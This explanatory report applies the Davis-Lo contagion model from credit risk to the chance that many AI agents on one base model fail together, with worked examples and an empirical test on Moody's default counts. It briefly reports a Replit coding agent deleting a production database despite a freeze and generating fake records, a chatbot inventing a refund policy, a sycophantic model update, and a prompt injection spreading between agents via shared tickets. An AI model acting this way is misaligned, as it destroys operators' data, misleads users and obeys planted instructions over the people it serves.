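# Estimating the risk that many AI agents fail at once: the Davis-Lo infection model and agents that share a base model

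## What a tail estimate for a fleet of agents is, and who needs one

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task largely without supervision, taking actions such as issuing a refund or changing code. It runs on a base model, a neural network with fixed weights, which are the numbers that training produced. One base model can run thousands of agents at the same time, each with its own instructions, tools and task. This makes it easy to add agents, but it also means that a weakness in one agent is probably shared by many others, which is much less true of human employees.

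A tail estimate for a fleet of agents is an estimate of how likely it is that a large part of the fleet fails at about the same time. Lenders have long had the same worry about the companies that owe them money. *Infectious defaults* (Davis and Lo, 2001) presents a small probability model in which a company can default (fail to pay its debts) for reasons of its own or catch the default from another company. If we replace the companies with agents, the model becomes a candidate for estimating the risk of mass failure among agents.

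### Deciding what counts

Suppose a company runs a fleet of 100 customer-service agents on one base model. AI agents have already failed in practice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for AI insurance, lists an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy, which the airline then had to honour. It also lists a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite an instruction to freeze all changes, and then generated about 4,000 fake records.

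Those two cases are easy to classify, but most are harder, and the failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Suppose each agent handles 2,000 conversations a month. If "failure" means at least one wrong statement, and one conversation in 1,000 contains a wrong statement, an agent has an 86% chance of failing in a given month. If it means at least one mistake that costs the company money to fix, and one conversation in about 34,000 contains such a mistake, the chance is 5.78%. The second definition is more useful to anyone who pays for the mistakes, so the example keeps it.

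Whoever makes the estimate must also decide whether an outage counts as a failure. When the base model's provider goes offline, all 100 agents stop, and an estimate that counts this as 100 failures will mostly measure the provider's uptime. In the example, an agent that only goes silent has not failed. A count of failures also doesn't measure the money at stake, which can vary widely. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the Air Canada loss at 812 Canadian dollars and cites it alongside a $110 million defamation claim against Google over AI-written search summaries.

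"Simultaneous" also needs a definition, because the length of the period changes the estimate. An agent with a 5.8% chance of failing in a month has a 51% chance of failing at least once in a year. Over a year, it is therefore more likely than not that at least 50 of 100 such agents will fail at least once, even if the failures are independent. If the period is too short, a single spreading problem can look like several unrelated ones. For example, if a harmful instruction takes a week to travel from agent to agent, daily counts will show several small, apparently unrelated events. The example in this report uses a period of one month and counts an agent once even if it fails five times in that month.

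### The independent baseline

The simplest assumption is that agents fail independently, the way separate coins land. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, with an average of 5.8 a month. The tail probability is the chance that at least some stated large number of agents fail in one period, and under independence it shrinks extremely fast. Twenty or more failures come up about once in a million months. Fifty or more have a probability of about 7 in 10^35. (The universe is less than 2 × 10^11 months old.)

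Risk managers often fix the probability and calculate the number of failures instead. The 99% value at risk is the smallest number of failures that the fleet exceeds in no more than 1% of months. For the independent fleet, it is 12. Expected shortfall is the average number of failures in the months that exceed this threshold. Here it is about 13.5, so those months are only slightly worse than the threshold on average.

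A second hypothetical fleet is the same size, but one month in 200 brings a bad update to its base model, and in that month each agent fails with probability 60%. The failure rate in ordinary months is 5.5%, which keeps the overall rate at 5.8%. The 99% value at risk is still 12, but the expected shortfall rises from 13.5 to about 41, and the probability of 50 or more failures rises from 7 in 10^35 to roughly 1 in 200. Anyone who watched only the average and the value at risk would see no difference between the two fleets.

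Pairwise failure correlation does show a difference, though a small one. It is the ordinary statistical correlation between two agents' outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the agent fails in the month and 0 if it does not. If m is each agent's overall failure probability, the correlation equals (P(both fail) − m²) / (m(1 − m)). It is 0 under independence. At 1, either every agent fails or none does; *Mixture models for modeling default correction*, a set of lecture slides from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compares that case to the passengers of one aeroplane. In the bad-update fleet the correlation is only 0.027. If one agent has failed, the chance that a second has also failed rises from 5.8% to 8.3%, which does not sound alarming.

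### Infection and shared cause

Many agents can fail at once through infection or through a shared cause. A cold spreads through an office by infection, as one person gives it to the next. A bad office lunch is a shared cause, and it may make half the staff ill without anyone catching the illness from a colleague.

Infection means that one agent's failure causes another's. For example, a customer-service agent might copy a malicious instruction from a customer's message into a shared ticket, where a second agent reads and follows it. Researchers have built self-spreading attacks of this kind, but according to Trout and colleagues none has yet caused a major loss. A shared cause, such as a change to the underlying model, can reach every application that uses the model without one application affecting another. This happened in 2025, when OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o to be more agreeable,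 then withdrew the update a week later because many users found the model sycophantic.

Credit researchers made the same distinction for company defaults. *Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) gives contagion and exposure to common risk factors as the two main explanations for defaults that cluster, with the collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970 as an example of contagion. It adds a case that does not fit neatly into either category. The failures of Enron and WorldCom exposed accounting irregularities that other firms might also have had, so each default changed the odds for the rest. Similarly, when a trick that works on one agent becomes public, attackers try it on every other agent with the same base model, so the first failure sets off others through a flaw they all share.

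Infection and a bad update need different remedies, since cutting the agents' contact with one another stops only the infection. But it may be impossible to tell from a monthly total of failures which of the two was the cause. Mori (2026) points out in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* that, for companies, quite different mechanisms can generate very similar distributions of default counts.

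A standard way to model shared causes is a mixture model, which draws a failure probability at random each month and has every agent fail independently with that probability. The bad-update fleet is a mixture with only two possible probabilities, 5.5% and 60%, but most mixtures in use allow a continuous range. HKUST derives the pairwise correlation as the variance of the drawn probability divided by m(1 − m), where m is its mean. For a given mean, a probability that varies more from month to month therefore gives more correlation and a heavier tail. In a large fleet, the agents' individual luck averages out and the fraction that fails is close to the probability drawn that month, so adding more agents does not reduce the risk from the shared cause.

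### From the diversity score to Davis and Lo

The Davis-Lo model came out of a practical problem with bonds. In the 1990s banks were pooling bonds and loans and selling securities that paid investors from the pool, and the rating agency Moody's had to judge how many of the bonds might default together. Moody's used a diversity score, which Duffie and Gârleanu (2001) describe in detail in *Risk and Valuation of Collateralized Debt Obligations*. It kept the binomial formula but applied it to an imaginary pool of fewer, independent bonds. Two firms in the same industry counted as 1.5 independent firms, three as 2, and ten as 4. The imaginary pool had the same total face value as the real one, a similar average default probability and, by some measure, the same total risk. In an example from the HKUST slides, a pool of 51 bonds becomes 33 independent bonds, each correspondingly larger.

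Applied to the bad-update fleet, the method replaces the 100 agents with about 27 independent ones, each standing for 3.7 real agents, so that the average and variance stay the same. For 50 real failures, 14 of the 27 must fail, which has a probability of roughly 5 in 100 billion. The correct probability is 1 in 200. This is a hard test for the method because all the correlation comes from a single rare month, and Duffie and Gârleanu note that Moody's would not rely on the score alone. Still, the two fleets have the same average and almost exactly the same pairwise correlation, yet their tail probabilities differ by a factor of about 100 million. Even a carefully measured correlation is therefore not enough to determine the tail without some account of how the failures come about.

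Davis and Lo presented their model as a "purely probabilistic alternative" to the diversity score. It has two parameters besides the size of the pool. The first, p, is the probability that a company, or here an agent, fails directly in the period, meaning that no other failure caused it. The second, q, is the infection probability, the chance that a given directly failed agent brings down a given healthy one. A formula uses these to give the probability of every possible number of failures, and it reduces to the binomial when q is zero. Rullière, Dorobantu and Cousin (2009), in *An extension of Davis and Lo's contagion model*, remark that the same study could easily apply to anything at risk of contagion, including people and buildings.

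That is true of the algebra, but the original model also treats direct failures as independent. Infection is the only way it links failures, so it leaves out shared causes such as a bad update. This is an awkward omission for agents that share one set of weights.

### Who would use the estimate

How much the omission matters depends on what the estimate is for. An insurer that wants to price expected loss needs the average number of failures and their average cost. If a failure costs $1,000 on average, the expected loss is $5,780 a month for both the independent fleet and the bad-update fleet, because clustering does not change it. A badly wrong tail does little harm here, as long as the overall failure rate is right. Trout and colleagues propose to estimate expected loss from performance tests and usage data, adjust it for the system and the sector, and add a separate charge for accumulation,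 meaning losses from one cause across many policies.

Limiting that accumulation demands much more of a tail estimate. An insurer may cover hundreds of companies whose agents all run on one base model, and it has to decide how much total exposure to accept. Trout and colleagues want catastrophe scenarios to include losses expected once in 100 or once in 250 years, which have probabilities of about 1 in 1,200 and 1 in 3,000 in any given month. (Banks work with similarly rare events. Das and colleagues mention capital meant to withstand clustered defaults at 99.9% confidence.) At the 1-in-1,200 level, the independent fleet has 14 failures and the bad-update fleet has about 65. An insurer that assumed independence when its fleet was exposed to bad updates could hold less than a quarter of the capital it needs.

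Insurance researchers wrote a good deal about this exposure in 2026. According to Trout and colleagues, three providers of base models account for over 80% of deployments. CSIS argues that pooling fails under such concentration because the pool is effectively one large policyholder rather than a thousand small ones. It cites a warning from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon that a single provider's mistake could become "1,000 or 10,000 losses". Visavadia (2026) reported in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* that Aon repeated the concern in November. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and found no public product that covers the accumulation of such losses across many insured clients. They also point out that a faulty base model, unlike a hurricane,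 has no outside trigger and no obvious scale of severity.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) takes the most drastic position, putting the failure correlation within a fleet on one base model near one. On that view, a bank should add up its agents' capital charges and take no credit for diversification. This is defensible as a cautious capital rule but hard to believe as a description of the example fleet, because with a correlation of one all 100 agents would fail together about once every 17 months and no agent would ever fail alone. Trout and colleagues argue that the risk is reduced because providers run several families of models with different weaknesses and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. The backup probably helps more with outages than with wrong actions, since someone has to notice that an agent is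 wrong before switching it over. For now, insurers handle accumulation by excluding it or by keeping policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues know of no current safety effort that focuses on modelling correlated failures across populations of agents.

An operator choosing between fleet designs can use a cruder estimate. If both designs' tail probabilities come out ten times too high, their ranking stays the same. But the estimate must get the effect of switching designs right. Suppose the operator moves 50 of the 100 agents to a second base model, and each base model independently has a bad month once in 200. Fifty or more failures in a month now practically require both base models to have a bad month at once, so their probability falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 40,000. But months with around 33 failures now come about once in 100 months, because either base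 model can have a bad month.

Even that gain assumes that the two providers fail independently. In *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, Rosanes (2026) reports that researchers at the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn that losses can correlate even when the providers differ. If one attack worked on both base models in the same month, the operator's risk would be back near 1 in 200.

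## How the Davis-Lo model computes the number of failures

The only inputs to the Davis-Lo model are the fleet size n, the direct failure probability p, and the infection probability q. Davis and Lo presented the model as easy to simulate, and the whole calculation fits in a spreadsheet.

### One agent in one month

X_i is 1 if agent i fails directly during the month, which happens with probability p, and 0 if it doesn't. For any other agent j, Y_ji is 1 if a direct failure of j would bring down i, which has probability q, and 0 if it wouldn't. The order of the subscripts matters, because an agent that writes tickets may infect the agent that reads them even if the reader can't infect the writer.

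The outcome for agent i is Z_i, which is 1 if the agent fails for either reason:

Z_i = X_i + (1 − X_i) · [1 − Π (1 − X_j Y_ji)]

The symbol Π multiplies together one term for each agent j other than i. If agent j fails directly and its infection reaches i, then X_j and Y_ji are both 1, so the term for j is 0 and the whole product is 0, whether or not other infections also reach i. The square bracket then equals 1 and agent i fails. If no infection reaches i, every term is 1, the bracket is 0, and agent i fails only if X_i is 1. The factor (1 − X_i) prevents an agent from being counted twice if it fails directly and is also infected.

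### From direct failures to a total

There is a shortcut that avoids adding up 100 of these expressions by hand. Let K be the number of agents that fail directly. Each agent fails directly with probability p, independently of the others, so K follows the binomial distribution with n trials and probability p.

Suppose that k agents fail directly. Each other agent escapes infection by any one of them with probability 1 − q, and by all k with probability (1 − q)^k, so its chance of failing is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is 5%, one direct failure gives every other agent a 5% chance of failing, and two give it a 9.75% chance, slightly less than 10% because both may infect the same agent. Given k, infections are independent across agents, so the total number of failures L is k plus a binomial number of infections among the other n − k agents. Mori writes the model in this two-stage form, and the easiest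 way to simulate it is also to draw K first and then the infections.

Summing over the possible values of k gives the distribution of the total. For h failures, with h at least 1,

P(L = h) = C(n, h) · Σ C(h, k) · p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) · [1 − (1 − q)^k]^(h − k) · (1 − q)^(k(n − h))

where the sum runs over k from 1 to h, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h agents from n. The probability of no failures at all is (1 − p)^n.

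From left to right, the formula's first factors count the ways to choose which h agents fail and which k of those fail directly. The next factors give the probabilities that those k agents fail directly and the other n − k do not, that each of the remaining h − k failed agents catches at least one infection, and that none of the k directly failed agents infects any of the n − h survivors. Davis and Lo proved this theorem. Rullière and colleagues restate it with the case k = h, where every failure is direct, as a separate first term, but the result is the same.

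A fleet of three agents is small enough to check by hand. Exactly two agents fail if only two fail directly and neither infects the third, or if only one fails directly and it infects just one of the others. The probability is 3 · [p²(1 − p)(1 − q)² + 2p(1 − p)²q(1 − q)]. With p at 1% and q at 5%, this is 0.31%, and over 90% of it comes from the case of one direct failure and one infection.

### The failure rate and the correlation

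The overall failure rate is easiest to find by asking how an agent survives. It must not fail directly, which has probability 1 − p, and none of the other n − 1 agents may both fail directly and infect it. Each of them does so with probability pq. The overall failure probability is therefore

m = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − pq)^(n − 1)

The same approach works for two agents at once. Both survive only if neither fails directly and each of the other n − 2 agents spares them both. Another agent spares both if it doesn't fail directly, or if it fails directly but infects neither of them, and the two probabilities add up to (1 − p) + p(1 − q)² = 1 − 2pq + pq². Subtracting what independence would give yields the covariance between two agents' outcomes:

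covariance = (1 − p)² · [(1 − 2pq + pq²)^(n − 2) − (1 − pq)^(2(n − 1))]

Dividing this by m(1 − m) gives the pairwise failure correlation.

These expressions match Mori's. The slides for HKUST's course *Quantitative and Statistical Risk Analysis*, the source of the 51-bond example, contain two misprints. One line gives the survival probability where the failure probability should be, and the formula for the variance of the total omits a term equal to the average number of failures. Setting q to zero reveals the second mistake, because the printed formula then gives −np², and a variance can't be negative.

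### The four assumptions

The derivation uses four assumptions, which Rullière and colleagues list in order to relax them:

- Independent direct failures with one p. Every agent has the same chance of failing directly, and one direct failure says nothing about the next.
- Independent infections with one q. Every agent is equally likely to infect every other, whether the two share a ticket queue or never exchange a word.
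- One infection is enough. A single successful infection brings an agent down, and there is no such thing as a weakened agent.
- Infected agents infect nobody. Only direct failures spread, so every chain of infection stops after one step.

The model has a simple formula only because the probabilities are equal. Torri, Giacometti and Farina (2026) point out in *Modeling portfolio loss distribution under infectious defaults and immunization* that the general version needs simulation, because the number of random variables grows with the square of the number of agents. A fleet of 100 agents has 100 direct-failure variables and 9,900 infection variables.

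### The fleet of 100 agents

Suppose the 100 customer-service agents have p = 1% and q = 5%. The failure rate is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.9995^99, or 5.78%, the same as in the independent fleet. Of the 5.8 failures in an average month, one is direct and 4.8 are infections. An operator who tested a single agent on its own would see only the 1% direct failure rate. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* asks whether a fleet can exceed an institution's tolerance even though each agent looks acceptable in isolation, and in this model it easily can.

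The correlation between any two agents' failures is 0.056, so if one agent has failed, the chance that a second has also failed rises from 5.8% to about 11%. The monthly number of failures has a standard deviation of 6.0, compared with 2.3 if agents failed independently.

Infection also makes months with no failures much more common. An agent can be infected only if another has failed directly, so 36.6% of months have no failures, compared with about one in 390 for the independent fleet. The probability of 20 or more failures in a month is about 2.8%, which is about once every three years, compared with once in a million months under independence. The 99% value at risk is 23 failures and the expected shortfall is about 27, roughly double the independent figures of 12 and 13.5.

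The chance of 50 or more failures is about 2 in 10 million, or once in roughly 390,000 years. This is far higher than if the agents failed independently. But the bad-update fleet, which has the same failure rate and half the correlation, has 50 or more failures more than 20,000 times as often.

The table splits the months by the number of direct failures, to show where the 2 in 10 million comes from.

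| Direct failures (K) | Share of months | Failure chance for each other agent | Average total failures | Chance of 50 or more | Share of the 50-or-more probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 5.0% | 6.0 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 18% | 9.8% | 11.6 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 14.3% | 16.8 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 18.5% | 21.8 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
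| 5 | 0.29% | 22.6% | 26.5 | 0.00001% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.046% | 26.5% | 30.9 | 0.002% | 4% |
| 7 | 0.0063% | 30.2% | 35.1 | 0.08% | 23% |
| 8 | 0.00074% | 33.7% | 39.0 | 1.1% | 39% |
| 9 | 0.000076% | 37.0% | 42.6 | 7% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.000007% | 40.1% | 46.1 | 23% | 8% |
| 11 or more | 0.0000006% | 43% or more | 49 or more | 51% | 1% |

Months with seven, eight or nine direct failures account for about 87% of the probability that at least half the fleet fails. Infection almost never spreads that far in months with fewer than seven direct failures, and although it often does in months with ten or more, those months are very rare. More common months, those with three or four direct failures, account for over four-fifths of the 2.8% chance of 20 or more failures.

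### Why the tail falls so fast

A large loss in this fleet requires many direct failures in the same month, and direct failures are independent in the model. Months with eight direct failures are about 8.5 times rarer than months with seven, and months with nine are nearly 10 times rarer than months with eight. Each additional direct failure also adds less to the total. The first raises the average total by six, but the eighth raises it by only four, because many of the agents it could infect have already failed.

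This makes the tail very sensitive to errors in p. If the true direct failure probability were 2% instead of 1%, the failure rate would roughly double, to 11.2%, but the chance of 50 or more failures would rise by a factor of about 150.

Infection can also produce a fat tail if one direct failure can do enough damage. Suppose q is 50% and p is only 0.12%, which keeps the failure rate at 5.8%. Almost nine months in ten pass without any failure, but a single direct failure brings down about half the fleet on average. The chance of 50 or more failures rises to about 1 in 15, and the pairwise correlation rises to 0.5. HKUST makes the general point for bonds that, at a fixed average number of defaults, more infection requires fewer direct defaults and moves probability from the middle of the distribution to both ends.

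Mori gives an example between these two extremes, a portfolio of 200 companies with a default rate of 2% and a correlation of 0.08. The model needs p = 0.12% and q = 7.6% to match these figures, so a direct default happens about once every four periods on average. The distribution of total defaults has two humps, one at zero and one near 16, the average total after a single direct default. Beyond the second hump the probability drops quickly, because a bigger loss needs several direct defaults at once. For a fleet of agents, the most important questions about the tail are therefore how many other agents one failure can bring down and whether that number is close to the loss that the insurer or operator fears.

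The fourth assumption, that infected agents infect nobody, has a large effect on the answer. In the 100-agent fleet, one direct failure infects about five others on average. If each of those could infect five more in the same month, and the infection kept spreading this way, it would almost always reach the entire fleet. Nearly all 100 agents would then fail in about 63% of months, which is almost every month with a direct failure. So with p = 1% and q = 5%, the chance of 50 or more failures is 2 in 10 million if infected agents infect nobody, but nearly two in three if they can infect others.

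### Very large fleets

The formulas become simpler when n is large and λ = np, the average number of direct failures, stays fixed. The number of direct failures then approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events, so the probability of k direct failures is close to e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. Those k agents are a negligible part of a large fleet, and chance differences among the other agents average out, so the share of the fleet that fails is close to 1 − (1 − q)^k.

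Sakata, Hisakado and Mori, in *Infectious Default Model with Recovery and Continuous Limits*, derive this limit and find

m = 1 − e^(−λq)

correlation = e^(−λq) · (e^(λq²) − 1) / (1 − e^(−λq))

For λ = 1 and q = 5%, the failure rate is 4.9% and the correlation is 0.049. Both are slightly below the 100-agent values because agents that fail directly are now a negligible share of the fleet.

In this limit the failed share can take only certain values: 0 with no direct failures, 5% with one, 9.75% with two, 14.3% with three, and so on. The distribution is a row of spikes that get lower and closer together towards the right. Sakata and colleagues plotted a case with 1,000 borrowers, an average of seven direct failures and q = 10%, and the curve visibly oscillates.

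In a huge fleet, half the agents fail only if at least 14 fail directly in one month, which has a probability of about 5 in a trillion. In the fleet of 100, most months with 50 failures had only seven to nine direct ones, because those agents counted towards the 50 and an unusually high number of infections could make up the rest. Neither effect matters much in a huge fleet, where a few direct failures are a tiny share of the total and chance variation in infections mostly averages out, so losing half the agents is even less likely there.

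The limit also makes the infection model a mixture model. The monthly totals would have the same distribution if a shared cause set every agent's failure probability each month to 0, 5%, 9.75% or a later step, with the same Poisson probabilities.

### Why p and q do not carry over to another fleet size

The limit above requires p to shrink as the fleet grows. An operator who estimates p and q on 100 agents and then expands the fleet would probably keep both numbers, which leads to absurd failure rates. With p = 1% and q = 5%, the failure rate is 10% for 200 agents, 40% for 1,000 and 99% for 10,000. In the fleet of 10,000, about 100 agents fail directly in an average month, and an agent that doesn't fail directly avoids infection by all 100 with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%. Rullière and colleagues warn that unchanged parameters can generate too many infections in large portfolios.

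This happens because q is a probability for each pair of agents. In a fleet of 10,000, each agent has 9,999 others that could infect it, and each of those that fails directly has a 5% chance of doing so.

Something has to change, and the choice determines the tail of the distribution. One option is to divide p by 100, so that 10,000 agents still have one direct failure a month on average. The failure rate is then 4.9% and the correlation 0.049, as in the limit. But this option is hard to justify, because buying more agents doesn't make each one 100 times more reliable.

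Dividing q by 100 seems more natural, because each agent deals with about as many others as before. The failure rate is again 5.8%, but the correlation falls to about 0.0006. The monthly count is nearly always within 200 of its average of 583, so large failures practically disappear. Sakata and colleagues prove in general that if q shrinks in proportion to 1/n while p stays the same, the correlation vanishes and the count becomes binomial. Splitting the 10,000 agents into 100 sealed groups of 100, each with the original p and q, gives almost the same spread in the total as dividing q by 100.

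Applying an estimate from a small fleet to a large one therefore also requires knowing how an agent's contacts change as the fleet grows. The model contains nothing about contacts.

### Extensions of the model

Later authors have relaxed each of the four assumptions, at the cost of extra parameters or heavier computation.

Rullière and colleagues extend the model to several periods. In each period, a healthy company can default directly or be infected, and companies that defaulted earlier, whether directly or by infection, can still infect others. This allows the domino effect that the original model rules out. For a fleet of agents, one could split the month into days, so that an agent infected on Monday can infect others on Tuesday. In the credit version, a company that defaults stays in default, but an operator can repair an agent and put it back to work, so a fleet version would need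 a rule for recovery. Davis and Lo also published a dynamic version, the "enhanced risk" model. *A Markovian Model of Default Interactions*, by Putyatin, Prieul and Maslova, gives a closed-form solution for it.

An infection threshold changes the third assumption so that an agent fails only after two infections, or some other minimum number, instead of after one. In the 100-agent fleet, requiring two infections cuts the failure rate from 5.8% to 1.1%, since most months have fewer than two direct failures. Rullière and colleagues suggest thresholds as a way to limit infection in large portfolios. They also note that a high threshold combined with a high q can make a crisis more sudden, because infection causes few defaults until a critical mass of companies has defaulted.

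One extension of the model assumes that direct failures are exchangeable rather than independent, and does the same for infections. Variables are exchangeable if swapping the labels of any two of them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The agents must still be alike, but their failures may depend on one another. The usual way to model this dependence is to draw p at random each period, as in a mixture model. The extension can therefore represent both a bad update and the infection that spreads from the agents it brings down. Rullière and colleagues drew both p and q from beta distributions, which are flexible distributions between 0 and 1, and tested the result on ten companies over ten periods. Compared with fixed p and q, the chance that all ten defaulted was clearly higher, but the chance that at least six defaulted was not always higher.

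Sakata and colleagues add recovery, the reverse of infection. Each healthy company has a chance q′ of rescuing a given company that would otherwise have defaulted directly. A fleet in which agents check and correct one another's work might behave like this. The effect can be strong, because a failing agent in a fleet of 100 may have over 90 healthy agents that could each rescue it. But in their model the rescued company can still infect others, which wouldn't fit a fleet where a correction also stopped the faulty output.

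The extension by Torri and colleagues replaces infection between pairs with system-wide infection and immunity. An agent that fails directly is infective with probability v. If at least one infective agent exists, the infection reaches the entire fleet at once, and every agent fails unless it is immune, which has probability u. In symbols,

Z_i = X_i + (1 − X_i)(1 − U_i) · [1 − Π (1 − X_j V_j)]

where U_i is 1 if agent i is immune and V_j is 1 if agent j would be infective on failing. A second infective agent adds nothing, because the first has already reached everyone. The failure rate is

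m = p + (1 − p)(1 − u) · [1 − (1 − pv)^(n − 1)]

Torri and colleagues chose this design partly for speed. It needs only three random variables per company, and their algorithm can handle portfolios of up to about 200 companies with different probabilities.

Mori shows that the Torri model is a Davis-Lo model in which Y_ji equals (1 − U_i)V_j. The infections are then not independent, because a failed agent infects either every agent that isn't immune or none at all. Suppose the 100 agents keep p = 1%, one direct failure in ten is infective, and 49% of agents are immune. The failure rate is still about 5.8%, but the chance of 50 or more failures is about 1 in 15 instead of 2 in 10 million. If an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a memory shared by the whole fleet, the resulting failures would resemble this case more than a series of separate infections.

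With the extra parameter, the failure rate and the correlation also no longer determine the tail. For Mori's portfolio of 200 companies, the Davis-Lo model gives a 99% value at risk of 33. Three versions of the Torri model with the same failure rate and correlation give 29, 38 and 70. The figure of 70 comes from the version in which system-wide infections are rarest.

Torri and colleagues combine their infection mechanism with a common factor, such as the state of the economy, in two ways. In the first, the common factor sets the probabilities of direct default, and infection then spreads from the companies that default. The second assumes that either infection or the common factor will operate in the coming period, and assigns a probability to each. This version is simpler to calculate, but it leaves out the case in which the common factor causes the first defaults and infection then causes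 more.

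## How well the model's tail has matched company defaults

In the longest test of the Davis-Lo model, Mori used Moody's annual counts of rated companies and how many of them defaulted, from 1920 to 2023. An average year had 2,573 companies and 40 defaults. The counts don't show which companies did business with one another or in what order they failed, so Mori could use them to test the shape of the distribution but not to test the mechanism directly.

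### The Vasicek model

Mori compared the Davis-Lo model with a rival that has no infection. The Vasicek model, a standard tool for setting bank capital, gives each company a score that depends partly on a common factor, such as the state of the economy, and partly on the company's own luck:

A_i = √ρ · F + √(1 − ρ) · ε_i

Here F is the common factor and ε_i is the luck of company i, all independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The asset correlation ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the common factor matters. A company defaults if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m is the overall default probability. Once F is known, companies default independently, each with probability

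Φ( (Φ⁻¹(m) − √ρ · F) / √(1 − ρ) )

The Vasicek model is a mixture model in which each company's chance of default depends on a shared factor F. Mori's fit for all issuers has an average default probability of m = 1.18% and a correlation of ρ = 0.136. With these values, each company has a 0.74% chance of default in a median year. The chance rises to 5.0% if F is two standard deviations below its average, and F falls at least that low about once in 44 years.

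The same formula also applies if there is no single economic factor and the default probability differs from year to year for a mixture of reasons. Mori shows that the two interpretations give exactly the same distribution of annual default counts. A good fit for the Vasicek model is therefore evidence that default probabilities vary over time, but it doesn't indicate why they vary.

### With constant parameters, the tail is too light

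Mori fitted each model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed counts as probable as possible. A lower negative log-likelihood means a better fit. For all issuers, it is 461.2 for Davis-Lo and 431.4 for Vasicek. The gap of about 30 means that the observed counts are roughly nine trillion times as probable under Vasicek. Both models have two parameters, so Vasicek's better fit isn't due to having more of them. Vasicek also fits better when Mori fits investment-grade (safer) and speculative-grade companies separately.

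The fitted Davis-Lo model has p = 0.113% and q = 0.379%. In a pool of average size, about three companies default directly each year, and each infects about ten others. This gives a reasonable number of defaults in ordinary years, but a disastrous year requires about a dozen independent direct defaults. The same weakness made the tail of the 100-agent fleet fall so fast.

The Davis-Lo model greatly underestimates how often very bad years occur. Mori rescaled each year's defaults to the average pool of 2,573 companies, and on that scale the two worst years had at least 141 defaults each. With the fitted parameters, the Davis-Lo model predicts a year that bad about once in 100,000 years. The Vasicek model predicts one about every 57 years, close to the observed two in 104.

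The variant by Torri and colleagues, in which one infective default reaches every company that isn't immune, does much worse, at 725.8. It allows essentially two kinds of year, with and without an infection. In a pool of thousands, almost the same share of companies defaults in every year of the same kind, whereas real default rates vary widely.

### Adding infection to yearly variation

Infection and a changing environment could both be at work, but the comparison so far treats them as alternatives. Mori therefore let the direct default probability vary from year to year, as in the Vasicek model, and added infection with a constant q. The negative log-likelihood fell from 431.4 to 413.8 for all issuers and from 417.7 to 401.3 for speculative-grade companies.

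A model with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the same model without it, so Mori used the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which penalize extra parameters. With 104 observations, an extra parameter has to lower the negative log-likelihood by more than 1 to meet the Akaike criterion and by more than about 2.3 to meet the Bayesian one. Improvements of 16 to 18 easily meet both. For investment-grade companies, the improvement is only 1.6, which meets only the Akaike criterion, so the evidence for infection is weak.

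The tail also improves. The table compares the models with the rescaled record.

| Issuers | Measure at 99% | Observed | Yearly variation only | Yearly variation and infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Value at risk | 141 | 170 | 136 |
| All | Expected shortfall | 180.0 | 220.9 | 169.7 |
| Speculative grade | Value at risk | 122 | 148 | 123 |
| Speculative grade | Expected shortfall | 140.5 | 184.3 | 149.2 |
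| Investment grade | Value at risk | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| Investment grade | Expected shortfall | 22.0 | 42.1 | 34.2 |

Surprisingly, adding infection makes the tail lighter. Without infection, the yearly default probability has to account for nearly all the variation in default counts, so the fitted probability varies widely and the model produces too many years with very high counts. Infection accounts for some of the ordinary variation, so the fitted probability varies less.

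The match at the 99% level is less impressive than it looks, because the observed value at risk is the figure from the second-worst of 104 years, and one more or one fewer bad year could change it a lot. At the 95% level, which rests on more years, the version with infection is still closer for all issuers, but the version without it is closer for speculative-grade companies. It gives 91 defaults, compared with 81 with infection and 92 observed. For all issuers, the version with infection is slightly too low on both 99% measures, while the version without it is too high, which someone setting capital might reasonably prefer.

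Even in the version with infection, the changing environment does most of the work. For all issuers, yearly variation in the direct default probability contributes an amount equal to 57.5% of the observed variance, and infection contributes 9%. Chance in the individual defaults adds less than 3%. (The three don't add up to 100% because the fitted model varies less than the data.)

### Is the improvement really infection?

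Mori tested whether infection improves the fit only because the Vasicek model assumes too simple a shape for the yearly variation. Replacing the model's single normal distribution with a mixture of two, still without infection, adds three parameters but lowers the negative log-likelihood for all issuers by only 1.1, compared with 17.5 for infection. So the improvement doesn't depend on that one assumption, although some other shape might still account for it.

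A bigger problem is that adding infection improves the fit little when Mori fits the later periods separately. For all issuers, the improvement is only 0.1 for 1950–1979 and 1.9 for 1980–2023. For speculative-grade companies, there is almost no improvement in either period. Most of the improvement over the full record must therefore come from the years before 1950, for which Mori gives no separate fit, or from differences between periods.

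The contrast between periods may have little to do with infection. The average number of rated companies rose from 860 in the first period to 4,276 in the second, and the default rate rose from 0.29% to 1.68%. With a fixed q, the Davis-Lo default rate rises with the size of the pool. The parameters that Mori fitted without yearly variation give 0.5% for 860 companies and 1.9% for 4,276. With infection, the model can thus explain the rise in defaults by the growth of the pool. But it would be odd for each company to become riskier because Moody's rated more of them. The default rate more likely rose because the mix of companies changed, since speculative-grade companies made up 28% of the pool in the first period and 39% in the second.

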